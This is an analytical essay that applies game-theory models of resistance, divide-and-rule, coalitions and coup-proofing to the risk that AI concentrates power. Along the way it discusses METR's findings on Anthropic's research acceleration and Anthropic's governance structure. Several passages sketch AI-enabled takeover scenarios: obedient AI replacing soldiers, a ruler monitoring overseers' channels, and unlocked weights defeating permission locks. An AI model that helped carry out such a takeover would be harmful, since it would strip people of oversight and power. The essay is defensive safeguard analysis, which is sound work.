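In the simplest version of his game, a ruler faces two groups and can take from both, one, or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group gives something up by challenging him, even if the challenge fails, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups take part.

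*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of the game in which each group the ruler robs loses 6 units. He receives 3 and the other 3 are wasted. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 unit to the other and keeps 2. The favoured group then gains by staying quiet. The victim knows this and, since a lone challenge is bound to fail, stays quiet too. If the ruler robs both groups, each has a reason to challenge him as long as it expects the other to do the same. He therefore takes less by robbing only one group, but is much safer.

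The ruler therefore wins if he meets the groups only once and they care only about their own gains. He can also win if they meet repeatedly but care little about the future, or if each expects the other to submit. Weingast showed that repeated meetings can protect the groups if each challenges every violation, whoever the victim is, until either submits, after which both give up for good. The favoured group then has something to lose by staying quiet, because the ruler will rob both groups from then on. With Cason and Mui's numbers, this deters the ruler from robbing either group if they give the next round's payoff more than a quarter of the weight they give the present one.

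That condition is easy to meet, but the same repeated game has another stable outcome in which the ruler robs the same group forever and nobody objects. Theory alone cannot determine which outcome people will reach. Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions of the repeated game with 378 people playing for cash, and compared them with 144 people from an earlier experiment in which players changed partners every round.

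| How people played | Rounds in which the leader robbed somebody |
|---|---|
| New partners each round, no messages | 92.5% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds, no messages | 67.4% |
| New partners each round, private messages | 75.3% |
| Same partners for 50 rounds, private messages | Under 45% |

The figures are for the later rounds of each session. After seeing what the leader had done, the two subordinates told each other only whether they intended to challenge him, and neither had to keep their word. Even so, these messages helped about as much as keeping the same partners did.

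The favoured player's message mattered most. Both subordinates resisted between 48 and 70 percent of the time when both had announced that they would, but never more than 4 percent of the time when the favoured player had made no such announcement. A promise to resist from the favoured player, who profits from the arrangement, is much more informative than one from the victim, whose willingness to fight is easy to predict.

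Leaders also took advantage of repetition by punishing favoured players who resisted. In one set of eight-round games, nine settled into regular robbery after only the favoured player had resisted in the first round, and in eight of those the leader made that player the next victim. In another version, Cason and Mui shuffled the subordinates' labels each round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. In a later experiment, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), Cason and Mui had groups rather than individuals make every decision and found the same rates of resistance and robbery, which makes it somewhat easier to apply the results to committees and companies.

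Players in the laboratory typically earned only 25 to 60 American or Australian dollars, and nobody risked prison. Real overseers would have more to fear from resisting and more to lose by submitting, so the percentages are a poor forecast of what they would do. The effects of secrecy and communication are more likely to carry over, because they depend on what each side can find out about the other.

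For AI overseers, the attitude of the company or agency the ruler has treated well may therefore decide the outcome. A developer that has just won the army's contracts is in the favoured player's position, and its rivals need a channel the ruler cannot read to find out whether it would refuse an illegal order. Cason and Mui expect leaders to try to observe their subordinates' conversations for this reason, and a ruler with frontier models could monitor far more of them than any secret police force could. Repeated interaction may help less than it did in the laboratory, because a successful AI-enabled coup might leave no later chance to punish anyone.

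### Paying one group with another's money

Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier developed a related model in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004) to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko of the Congo could ruin their countries and stay in office for decades. The ruler in their model can exploit every group at once without ever paying a bribe, whereas the ruler in Weingast's game may share his takings with a favoured group.

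The ruler taxes two groups heavily. Either group can propose to remove him, but the proposal succeeds only if the other group agrees. Before the other group answers, the ruler can impose a punishing tax on the group that made the proposal and offer the other group the proceeds if it refuses to join. If the offer is large enough, the other group accepts. Each group can foresee this, so neither proposes to remove him, and he keeps taxing both without ever having to pay what he would have offered.

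How large the offer must be depends on how much the second group values future years. Suppose removing the ruler would save the group 30 units a year. If it values each year half as much as the year before, the savings are worth 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, or 60 in total, and any one-off payment above 60 will buy its refusal. If it values each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, the savings are worth 300. A ruler who could raise 100 would survive in the first case but not in the second.

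The model therefore predicts that the ruler wins when he has plenty of money that does not depend on his subjects' cooperation, such as mineral wealth or foreign aid. He also wins when the groups are short-sighted, or when the economy is so unproductive that they would gain little from removing him. The prediction about money fits the finding that rulers with oil are more willing to adopt voting rules that keep their opponents divided.

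A government that controlled the supply of chips could make the same kind of threat to AI companies. It could deny chips to a company that organised a refusal and promise them to a competitor that didn't join it. The punishment would work quickly, because a company without new chips soon falls behind. The companies may also be short-sighted, since a chief executive who thinks the next twelve months will settle who leads in AI will value chips today very highly.

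The threat works only if the ruler can single out a company. If the law fixed the conditions for export licences and data centre permits, and a court could enforce them promptly, he would have less to take from one company and give to another. The companies could also try to bind one another with a contract that penalised separate deals, but they would usually need the state to enforce it. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, identifies this problem for elites in general, who have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks.

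### Stolen elections and the choice to protest

Magaloni (2010), in *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule*, asks how opponents without weapons can make an autocrat accept defeat. In her model, the ruling party decides whether to steal the election, and then each of two opposition parties decides whether to accept the result or call its supporters into the streets.

Her condition for accepting a stolen election can be put in four quantities. Let *u* be what an opposition party would get from a clean election, *b* the value of the seats and jobs it gains or loses under the fraud, *l* the support it would later lose from angry voters, and *w* what it can expect from an uprising that both parties join. The party accepts the fraud if

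*u* + *b* − *l* > *w*

If this holds for even one of the two parties, the ruler can buy off that party and leave the other to protest alone. The seats he steals must still be worth more to him than the damage to his reputation and the cost of enforcing the result.

Suppose a party would get 30 from a clean election, the ruler offers it another 10, and it would lose 5 in support by accepting. Accepting is then worth 35. If a successful uprising would be worth 80 to the party and a failed one nothing, a 40 percent chance of success makes the uprising worth 32, so the party accepts. At 50 percent, the uprising is worth 40, so the party refuses.

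Mexico's 1988 presidential election follows this pattern. The ruling party committed massive fraud against Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a left-wing candidate. On election night the conservative National Action Party (PAN) joined him in denouncing the fraud, but it soon backed away. Soldiers were waiting in basements in Mexico City, and the official results gave the PAN enough seats that the government would need its votes to amend the constitution. Most PAN voters stayed loyal because they disliked the left even more than the fraud. In Gabon, President Omar Bongo ended the unrest after a disputed election by bringing six opposition leaders into his government. He later won a huge victory over a divided opposition and broke his promise to create an independent electoral commission.

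The ruler loses when neither opposition party will take the bribe and he would rather leave office than face an uprising. The opposition's surest way to bring this about is to unite before the vote. In Senegal in 2000, all seven opposition candidates backed Abdoulaye Wade in the second round, and the Socialist Party gave up power peacefully after forty years. Kenya's ruling party also accepted its defeat in 2002. Voters can also pressure the parties into uniting. In Georgia in 2003, so many people protested against a stolen parliamentary election that two other opposition leaders joined Mikheil Saakashvili, whose party claimed to have won.

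Magaloni expects such revolts when hostility to the regime outweighs the opposition's ethnic, religious and economic divisions, and when voters are not too attached to particular parties. Established parties with jobs and seats to protect are easier to co-opt. AI companies may also become easier to co-opt as they grow, because they have more government contracts to lose. Desierto and Koyama add in *The political power of civil society* that organisations are most effective when they include both political insiders and ordinary citizens. Insiders can weaken a ruler directly by defecting, while citizens have to make the country hard to govern until insiders defect.

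In all these cases, the outcome depended on the army. Georgia's president declared a state of emergency, but the armed forces refused to support him and he resigned. Ukraine's army would not back Viktor Yanukovych the following year. Magaloni's model does not explain the soldiers' choice, which she calls an important limitation. AI would change this part of the model most, because obedient AI could replace the soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises this danger. If armed robots cut the chance of a successful uprising to 10 percent, the uprising in the example would be worth 8, and the party would accept the fraud even without a bribe.

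What the public knows also affects whether the opposition unites. In a second version of the model, voters cannot tell whether the election was clean, and moderate voters believe an accusation only if both opposition parties make it. A party that protests alone then loses support even when it is right. The voters' uncertainty can help the ruler, but it hurts him if enough voters distrust the regime completely, because an opposition party then gains by challenging even a clean election and he cannot prove it was clean.

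That second possibility explains why some autocrats let an independent commission run elections. Magaloni argues that they do this when they expect to win honestly and their opponents could otherwise spoil the victory with protests. Both conditions held in Mexico in 1994, after an armed uprising in the south and the murder of the ruling party's candidate. The government was comfortably ahead in the polls when it gave up control of the electoral commission's board.

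The economist Roger Myerson finds a similar motive in a model of leaders who compete for power. Supporters fear that a leader will not reward them after he wins, so few will back one whom nobody can hold to account. A leader does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down. In both models the ruler accepts a body that can act against him because he needs other people, either to avoid unrest or to win power. A ruler whose AI could suppress protests and replace supporters would not need them for either purpose, so the best time to obtain such concessions is before he has such AI.

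### Making silence count as refusal

In all three models, the ruler keeps what he has unless several parties take a risk at the same moment. Rules for AI can sometimes reverse this advantage by making permission expire. If the president's use of an AI model ended every month unless the five bodies renewed it, frightened or divided overseers would no longer help him by doing nothing. He would need their signatures, and each of them could refuse without knowing what the others had decided.

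In the earlier example, where each body has a 70 percent chance of resisting, a president who needed all five to renew would fail 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent if four of the five had to act together to stop him. But requiring unanimous renewal would also end 41 percent of legitimate uses at the first vote. Requiring three of the five signatures would stop the misuse 84 percent of the time and let 99 percent of legitimate uses continue.

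Another safeguard would let any one body order a short pause but require three to make it permanent. A single determined judge or inspector could then give the others time to examine the evidence. Honest mistakes would still delay many legitimate uses but would permanently end fewer than one in a hundred. Even a short pause might be unacceptable for some uses, such as defending a power grid during an attack, so those would need separate rules agreed in advance.

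Expiry favours the overseers only if the system stops when permission runs out, and a legal deadline cannot stop a president who already controls the machines. Technical locks on chips or weights might stop him, but not if he had an unlocked copy of the weights and enough chips of his own to run it, because he would then no longer need the five bodies' permission.

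## Whether a division of power lasts

Rules about who must approve a use of AI protect the public only while the parties that share this authority keep their power. Some parties may push others out, or one may become so powerful that the others' objections no longer matter. A constitution or a treaty can slow either process. Where nobody can enforce one, whether the division of power lasts depends on the parties' own interests.

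### When members can expel one another

A junta can shrink repeatedly, as a majority expels the rest and then a majority of the survivors does the same. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) explains why this process can stop before only one member is left.

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, such as troops or votes. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel everyone else, and the remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Members therefore want to stay in the group and share with partners who are as weak as possible. But they also look ahead, and won't help expel a colleague if they would later be expelled themselves. A group is stable if every subgroup strong enough to take over would itself break up afterwards.

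Suppose the members have nearly equal power, but no two have exactly the same amount. A group of two is unstable because the slightly stronger member has more than half the power and can expel the other. A group of three is stable because, although any two could expel the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next and so refuses to take part. A group of four shrinks to three, since three members have about three-quarters of the power and know they will be safe together. A group of five also shrinks to three, because three members have about 60 percent of the power. A group of seven is stable because three members have too little power to take over, and a group of four, five or six could take over but would not last.

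The stable sizes under majority power are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each double the previous size plus one. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, infers that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

Distrust protects the group of three by stopping two members from combining against the third, whereas distrust among opposition parties benefits a ruler. If two of the three found a way to trust each other completely, the third would be in danger.

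Adding a member can destabilise a group. Suppose three members with powers of 11, 12 and 13 share control, and a fourth with a power of 10 joins them. The three weakest now hold 33 of the total 46, well over half, and each would get a larger share without the strongest. They expel that member, and the group is back to three. Losing a member is worse, because if one of the original three went bankrupt or resigned, the stronger of the remaining two would soon expel the other and have sole control.

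Requiring a larger majority for expulsion does not simply make groups more stable. If a subgroup needs more than two-thirds of the power, the same reasoning gives different stable sizes:

| Nearly equal members | If more than half can expel the rest | If more than two-thirds can expel the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shrinks to 1 | Stable |
| 3 | Stable | Shrinks to 2 |
| 4 | Shrinks to 3 | Stable |
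| 5 or 6 | Shrinks to 3 | Shrinks to 4 |
| 7 | Stable | Stable |

Under the higher requirement, two partners are safe because neither can expel the other. This also means that two members of a three-member group can safely expel the third. Only a rule that no member can be removed without their own consent makes groups of every size stable, and that rule also protects a member who deserves to be removed.

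All this assumes that members are roughly equal. A member with more power than all the others combined can expel them at once. In Forethought's plan for a joint AI project, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so changing the membership must require more than a simple majority.

The model also assumes that members cannot make binding promises, that expulsion is final, and that nobody's power changes except through expulsions. The first assumption fits a junta, but not two companies with a contract that a court will enforce. If members can make enforceable contracts, a group of any size can last. The model also fits competing AI developers poorly, because they have no vote on whether their competitors exist. It fits better where a few parties jointly control something and can cut one another off from it, such as the members of an international project or the agencies that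 hold the keys to an AI model.

Even there, the model is a poor guide to who would lose out. If the five leading developers' power in the model matched their estimated computing power in December 2025, the surviving group would be Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. If DeepMind's estimate were 3 percent higher, Anthropic would replace Meta, because DeepMind would then outweigh Meta and SpaceXAI combined. The estimate for DeepMind could be wrong by far more than that. The model does still support the general warning that a safeguard designed for three parties may fail with four or two.

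### How allies restrain a leader

A leader can also gain power without expelling anyone. Milan Svolik treats dictatorship as a partnership between a ruler and the allies he needs, such as generals and party bosses. The ruler promises them a share of power, but no court will enforce the promise, so they protect themselves by threatening to remove him. Svolik found that insiders bring down most dictators, but he argues that the threat restrains a ruler only if it is credible and his allies can see when he takes more than his share.

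An example with invented numbers shows how the threat can disappear. Suppose the allies would gain 100 by removing the ruler, nothing if they tried and failed, and 40 if they left him alone. They will act only if their chance of success is above 40 percent. If it starts at 60 percent, the ruler has reason to let them keep the 40. He then replaces the commander of the palace guard with a cousin, which lowers their chance to 45 percent, just enough to keep the threat credible. A second such move lowers it to 30 percent. The allies would now do better to leave him alone, so he can start to take back the 40.

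The allies should have acted after the first move, if they noticed it and understood what it meant. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, a post that seemed largely administrative, and used it to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. By the time his rivals recognised the danger, they could no longer outvote him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, as opposed to a contested one, whose allies can still remove him.

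Secrecy can hurt a ruler too. Allies who cannot see what he is doing may move against him on a false suspicion, so he may accept a council or party committee that meets regularly and lets them check. Such a body restrains him only while the allies are strong enough to act on what they learn, so its survival is weak evidence that it still does. In *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Myerson cites Svolik's finding that a leader's vulnerability to his inner circle may be the main factor in how long an autocracy lasts.

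AI could weaken both of Svolik's conditions. It could make a ruler's moves harder to see, since a change in a model's training attracts less attention than a new commander of the guard. It could also remove a tradeoff that has limited rulers until now. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, note that dictators often give loyalists jobs that call for competence, which makes the dictators safer but their governments worse. With an AI system that was both obedient and capable, they would not have to choose between loyalty and competence.

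The same two conditions apply to restraining a leading AI company. Other developers, regulators and the public have to know how far ahead it is, and somebody has to be able to stop it.

Recent experience suggests that even a cooperative company will limit what outsiders can learn. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative. Anthropic's reason, a sensible one, was that the material could accelerate other developers. Publishing the details would let others see the company's position and help them catch up, but it would also intensify the race that worries supporters of a single project. Showing the evidence to an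 evaluator in confidence avoids this, though the public then has to trust the evaluator's conclusions.

Observers can also disagree about what they see. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a specialist with unusual access can disagree with the company about that threshold, a legislator with a public summary has little chance of noticing when a lead becomes dangerous.

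### How faster research could widen a lead

The small lead that worries Cotra could become very large even if the follower never falls further behind in time.

Measure progress in units, with one unit equal to a month of work at the old pace. Suppose that a developer's pace doubles with every 12 units it completes, so that a developer at level *x* advances at

pace = 2^(*x*/12) units per month

One developer starts at level 3 and its rival at level 0. After a year, the leader is at about 33 and the rival at about 20. The rival still reaches each level less than three months after the leader, as at the start, but the gap has grown from 3 units to almost 13, which is more than a year of progress at the old pace.

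The numbers are invented, and the formula cannot hold for long because the leader's pace would become infinite during the fifteenth month. Something would have to slow the process before then, and the outcome for everyone else would depend heavily on whether that happened before the gap became decisive.

METR's assessment is the best public evidence on how far this has gone. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That estimate is based on an internal index that combines many benchmarks, and other reasonable analyses produce anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to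 AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessors are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Her reasoning has several steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train it and on better methods, which make each chip go further. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods and compute had each supplied half of it, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
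2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips is unchanged, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the faster pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is about tenfold.

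Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her figure. She acknowledges that her estimate is very uncertain, and staff may be poor judges of their own productivity. Still, the steps in her estimate show why AI labour could concentrate power. A company cannot quickly hire ten times as many good researchers, but it might get the equivalent from a sufficiently capable model and enough chips. If it kept that model to itself, no competitor could buy the same advantage.

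METR did not assess whether Anthropic was pulling ahead of its competitors. When it included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. This difference is weak evidence of a growing lead, because METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

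### Why leads might stay small

According to Cotra, the leading companies were still close together in June 2026, after about eight months of this faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic then had a poor third quarter compared with OpenAI, partly because of an impressive OpenAI model and users' dislike of several Anthropic models. So the company whose research METR found to be accelerating did not pull far ahead of its main competitor during the period METR studied.

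One likely reason is that the competitors are speeding up as well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that METR's findings match what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying about their own work. If every developer's pace doubles at once, a competitor that was three months behind can reach the leader's current position in six weeks, but the leader advances in the meantime, so the gap remains. Shared acceleration does not by itself favour the leader. The danger arises when a developer's pace depends on its own best model and the leader's model is much better than the others'.

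Chips also limit what AI labour can achieve. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and chips for experiments are equally important, researchers with ten times the labour and the same chips would find better methods only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). A rival with as much AI labour as the leader and twice the chips would find them about 1.4 times as fast. Compute is still spread fairly evenly among the top developers, and a follower with money can rent more. A government or cloud company that wanted to preserve the division could also give followers priority access to chips.

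Work other than coding may hold research back. Thomas Kwa, whose view other people at METR dispute, considers the case in which this work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers had spent half their time on coding, even instant coding could at most double their output. They could test more ideas without having more good ones. This argument weakens as AI does more of the other work, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

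Finally, followers have an easier task than the leader, which has to find each improvement first, at growing cost. Followers can learn from the leader's published work, hire its staff or observe that something is possible. Companies can restrict all of these except the last. A leader whose AI did nearly all the research would have fewer employees to lose and less reason to publish, so followers would probably get the least help when they most needed it to keep up.

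The developers' relative sizes have also changed quickly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimated in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three to fourfold. At those rates, a company one-third the size of its competitor would draw level within about a year. Anthropic's growth then slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, equivalent to a little over fourfold a year. The coalition model treats power as fixed, which it plainly isn't in this industry. Rapid change can undo a lead, but it can also create one, so a division of power that looks safe this year may look less safe next year.

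These arguments suggest that a runaway lead is less likely in the near future. They are much weaker for the period after AI can do nearly all of the research, when Cotra expects a lead of a few months to matter. Power has stayed divided among developers even though one of them doubled its pace, but nobody knows whether it would stay divided after a tenfold increase.

Companies can also become less independent of one another without merging. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Google, already a competitor and a supplier of computing power, bought about $10 billion of its stock. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers to help finance the rent, bought about $1 billion. A developer that depends on another company for its chips, its financing and part of its capital is a less reliable check on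 that company than the number of developers suggests.

### A trust and seven founders

Anthropic also divides power internally, and its recent history shows how such an arrangement can change. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a split of control between two main holders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees get a separate class of stock that votes only on limited matters.

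Anthropic’s public shareholders have one vote per share but can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the total vote. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree how to cast their share's votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Founders who want to keep outside investors from deciding therefore have a good reason to settle their differences.

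The arrangement meets both of Svolik's conditions, at least on paper. Directors chosen by the trust can ask what the company is doing, and a majority of the board can normally dismiss a chief executive. In practice, the trust's majority has depended on whether it had filled its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had chosen only three. Shareholders had elected the other three, two of them founders. The chief executive, who was one of the six, could break a tie, so the trust's directors would have lost a vote that set them against the directors elected by shareholders.

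The rules also changed quickly. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders were about to receive extra voting power for the first time. By late October the new structure was in the company's filing, and by the end of November the public owned shares under it. The founders reportedly wanted to protect themselves from pressure by outside shareholders. The extra votes could help them put safety before profit, but they also give the seven founders a great deal of power they did not have in the summer.

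The trust's position isn't permanent either. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In the coalition model, this would be a contest in which two of the three parties can defeat the third, except that the company's charter is a binding promise that courts will enforce. Because the charter sets out what each party can do to the others, the power to amend it matters more than most of the powers it lists.

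The balance will also shift over time. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run the company after enough founders leave. According to loops, the trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public.

The employees' role may change first. Today, founders who wanted to overrule the trust would have to persuade a large workforce, some of whom would probably talk to journalists. If AI replaced most of the staff, the same class of stock could belong to a few dozen people the founders had chosen to keep.

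## What divided armies and secret police show

Companies have divided control over frontier AI for only a few years, but rulers have divided their armed forces for centuries. An army strong enough to defend a government can also overthrow it. Many rulers therefore keep other forces outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force, a militia or a rival intelligence service, so that no force can overthrow them alone. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is the closest historical parallel to dividing military AI, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

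### How a second force stops a coup

Coup plotters usually control only part of the army. They seize a few important places, announce that they have won and hope everyone else accepts it. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin considers two ways a second armed force could make this harder.

A separate presidential guard makes a coup harder to organise. Commanders within a single army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but they rarely meet the head of the guard, so they may have to act without knowing what the guard will do. The guard also has a lot to lose, because a new ruler might disband it or fear that the old ruler would use it to return. The plotters can promise to keep the guard, but they cannot make that promise binding, so its members have a reason to fight even if the coup seems to be succeeding.

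De Bruin looked for both obstacles in 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, resistance driven by fear of what a new regime would do mattered much more than the difficulty of organising the plot. She had reached the same conclusion in a 2018 article, which Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'État* summarises. Counterbalancing therefore works mainly because it creates armed people whose jobs depend on the current ruler.

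### Fewer successful coups, but no fewer attempts

De Bruin also tested counterbalancing statistically. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes how she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and press reports to build a record of the security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. The record covers who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, which let her identify the forces capable of opposing the army. Many earlier studies had looked mostly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing was why they survived.

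She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But those rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the chance of an attempt the following year.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a ruler faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical rate. His yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 5 percent. He then creates a guard that lowers the success rate to 30 percent, but angry officers double the chance of an attempt in the first year, so his risk that year rises to 6 percent. If he survives that year and the chance of an attempt returns to 10 percent, his yearly risk falls to 3 percent, lower than before he created the guard.

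De Bruin accepts that her data cannot prove that new forces provoke coups, since rulers may create them because they already expect a coup attempt. Research by Jun Koga Sudduth makes this second explanation somewhat less likely. Joseph Wright reports in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) that she found dictators tend to reorganise their forces when the risk of a coup seems low, because officers are then less able to punish them for it.

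Ghana's President Kwame Nkrumah misjudged that risk. *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), a short note by De Bruin about one page of her book, describes how he sought approval for a militia, supposedly to support Rhodesian independence. The militia would also have been "separate from the army and designed as a counter to it". Rumours spread that he would enlarge his presidential guard again, and army officers concluded that he meant to replace them. They overthrew him in February 1966.

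De Bruin compares Nkrumah with three other rulers who created new forces, and suggests that the kind of force matters.

| Ruler | Main new force | Outcome | Coup attempts in the year after any country created such a force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana | Presidential guard | Overthrown in 1966 | No clear change |
| Modibo Keïta, Mali | Popular militia | Overthrown in 1968 | More likely |
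| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone | Militarised police | Stayed in power | No clear change |
| Fidel Castro, Cuba | Militarised police | Stayed in power | No clear change |

New intelligence services also made coup attempts more likely. Ghana does not fit the general pattern for presidential guards, perhaps because Nkrumah was planning a militia at the same time. Four cases are too few to be sure, but officers may object less to better-armed police than to a force that could do the army's own job.

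Other studies are less consistent. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell, 2012), which uses a global sample from 1961 to 2000, concludes that counterbalancing is effective. But a later study, *Coup-proofing*, points out that Powell found no significant link between a country's number of ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their outcomes. The effect he did find came from the presence of paramilitary forces. Whether division seems to work can therefore depend on how researchers define a divided army.

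Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considers this consistent with her results, since she did not find fewer attempts either, but he would like to see whether her finding about coups' success holds for other measures of counterbalancing. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which is also sceptical, finds that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but that rulers still faced a high risk even when they stayed in power for a long time. On this view, dividing the forces helps a ruler stay in power longer but does not make officers more loyal.

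There is fairly strong evidence that division does not deter plotters. The evidence that it makes their coups fail is good but depends more on the measure used.

Division can also make a failed coup much more destructive. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to do so where a second armed force exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup in 1965 turned into a civil war. Two armed forces of similar strength can keep fighting, whereas the losing side has little to fight with if the army is the only serious force.

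### When the counterweight turns

Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, had taken power in a coup. In 2013 he created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), drawing on militias that had fought for the government in Darfur, and a 2017 law placed the force under his command. Its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually known as Hemedti, was supposed to protect him from the army.

In April 2019, after months of protests, Hemedti joined the generals who removed Bashir. That June, security forces led by the RSF attacked a protest camp in Khartoum and killed more than 100 people. Hemedti became deputy to the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, on the governing council, and in October 2021 the two men overthrew the civilian-led government they had been sharing power with.

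They then quarrelled over whether the RSF should merge into the army over about two years, as the army wanted, or ten, as the RSF wanted. War broke out between them on 15 April 2023 and drove more than ten million people from their homes. In 2025 the army recaptured Khartoum, and the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.

Wagner, a Russian private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, fits the definition of a counterweight less well than the National Guard and the Federal Protective Service, which protected Vladimir Putin at home while Wagner fought in Syria, Africa and Ukraine. But Wagner was a large armed force outside the defence ministry's command, and Putin let Prigozhin publicly denounce the ministry's leaders for months. The state also paid for Wagner. After the mutiny, Putin said the government had spent about 86 billion roubles on its pay and bonuses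 in a single year.

In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 23 June Prigozhin rebelled. His men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight, shot down several military aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. He stopped the next day, after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus helped negotiate a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later. Putin kept his post, and the National Guard received heavier weapons.

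In both countries, the fighting began when the authorities tried to bring the separate force under the army's control. This fits De Bruin's explanation that counterweights resist coups because a new ruler might disband them. They may also fight a government that tries to disband them, so rulers may be unable to peacefully abolish a force they created by decree.

### Divided secret police and violence against the public

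A ruler also has to fear an uprising. Greitens (2016) argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that no ruler can organise his security services to protect best against both a coup and an uprising. Rulers who mainly fear other members of the elite build fragmented services, with overlapping duties and no one to coordinate them, and staff them from a narrow social group. Those who mainly fear the public build a unified service with staff and informants throughout society.

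Saddam Hussein's Iraq had four main intelligence and security agencies and four military forces, including the Republican Guard, and no authority coordinated them. East Germany relied mainly on one security agency, the Stasi.

Greitens finds that fragmented secret police use more violence, for two reasons. First, they often don't know who is organising the opposition, because competing agencies hide information from one another and spend time spying on each other, and agents from a narrow group have few contacts outside it. As a result, they arrest or kill people more indiscriminately. Second, they have more incentive to be brutal. An agency can win the ruler's favour by appearing tougher than its rivals, and its agents face few social consequences for hurting people from other groups.

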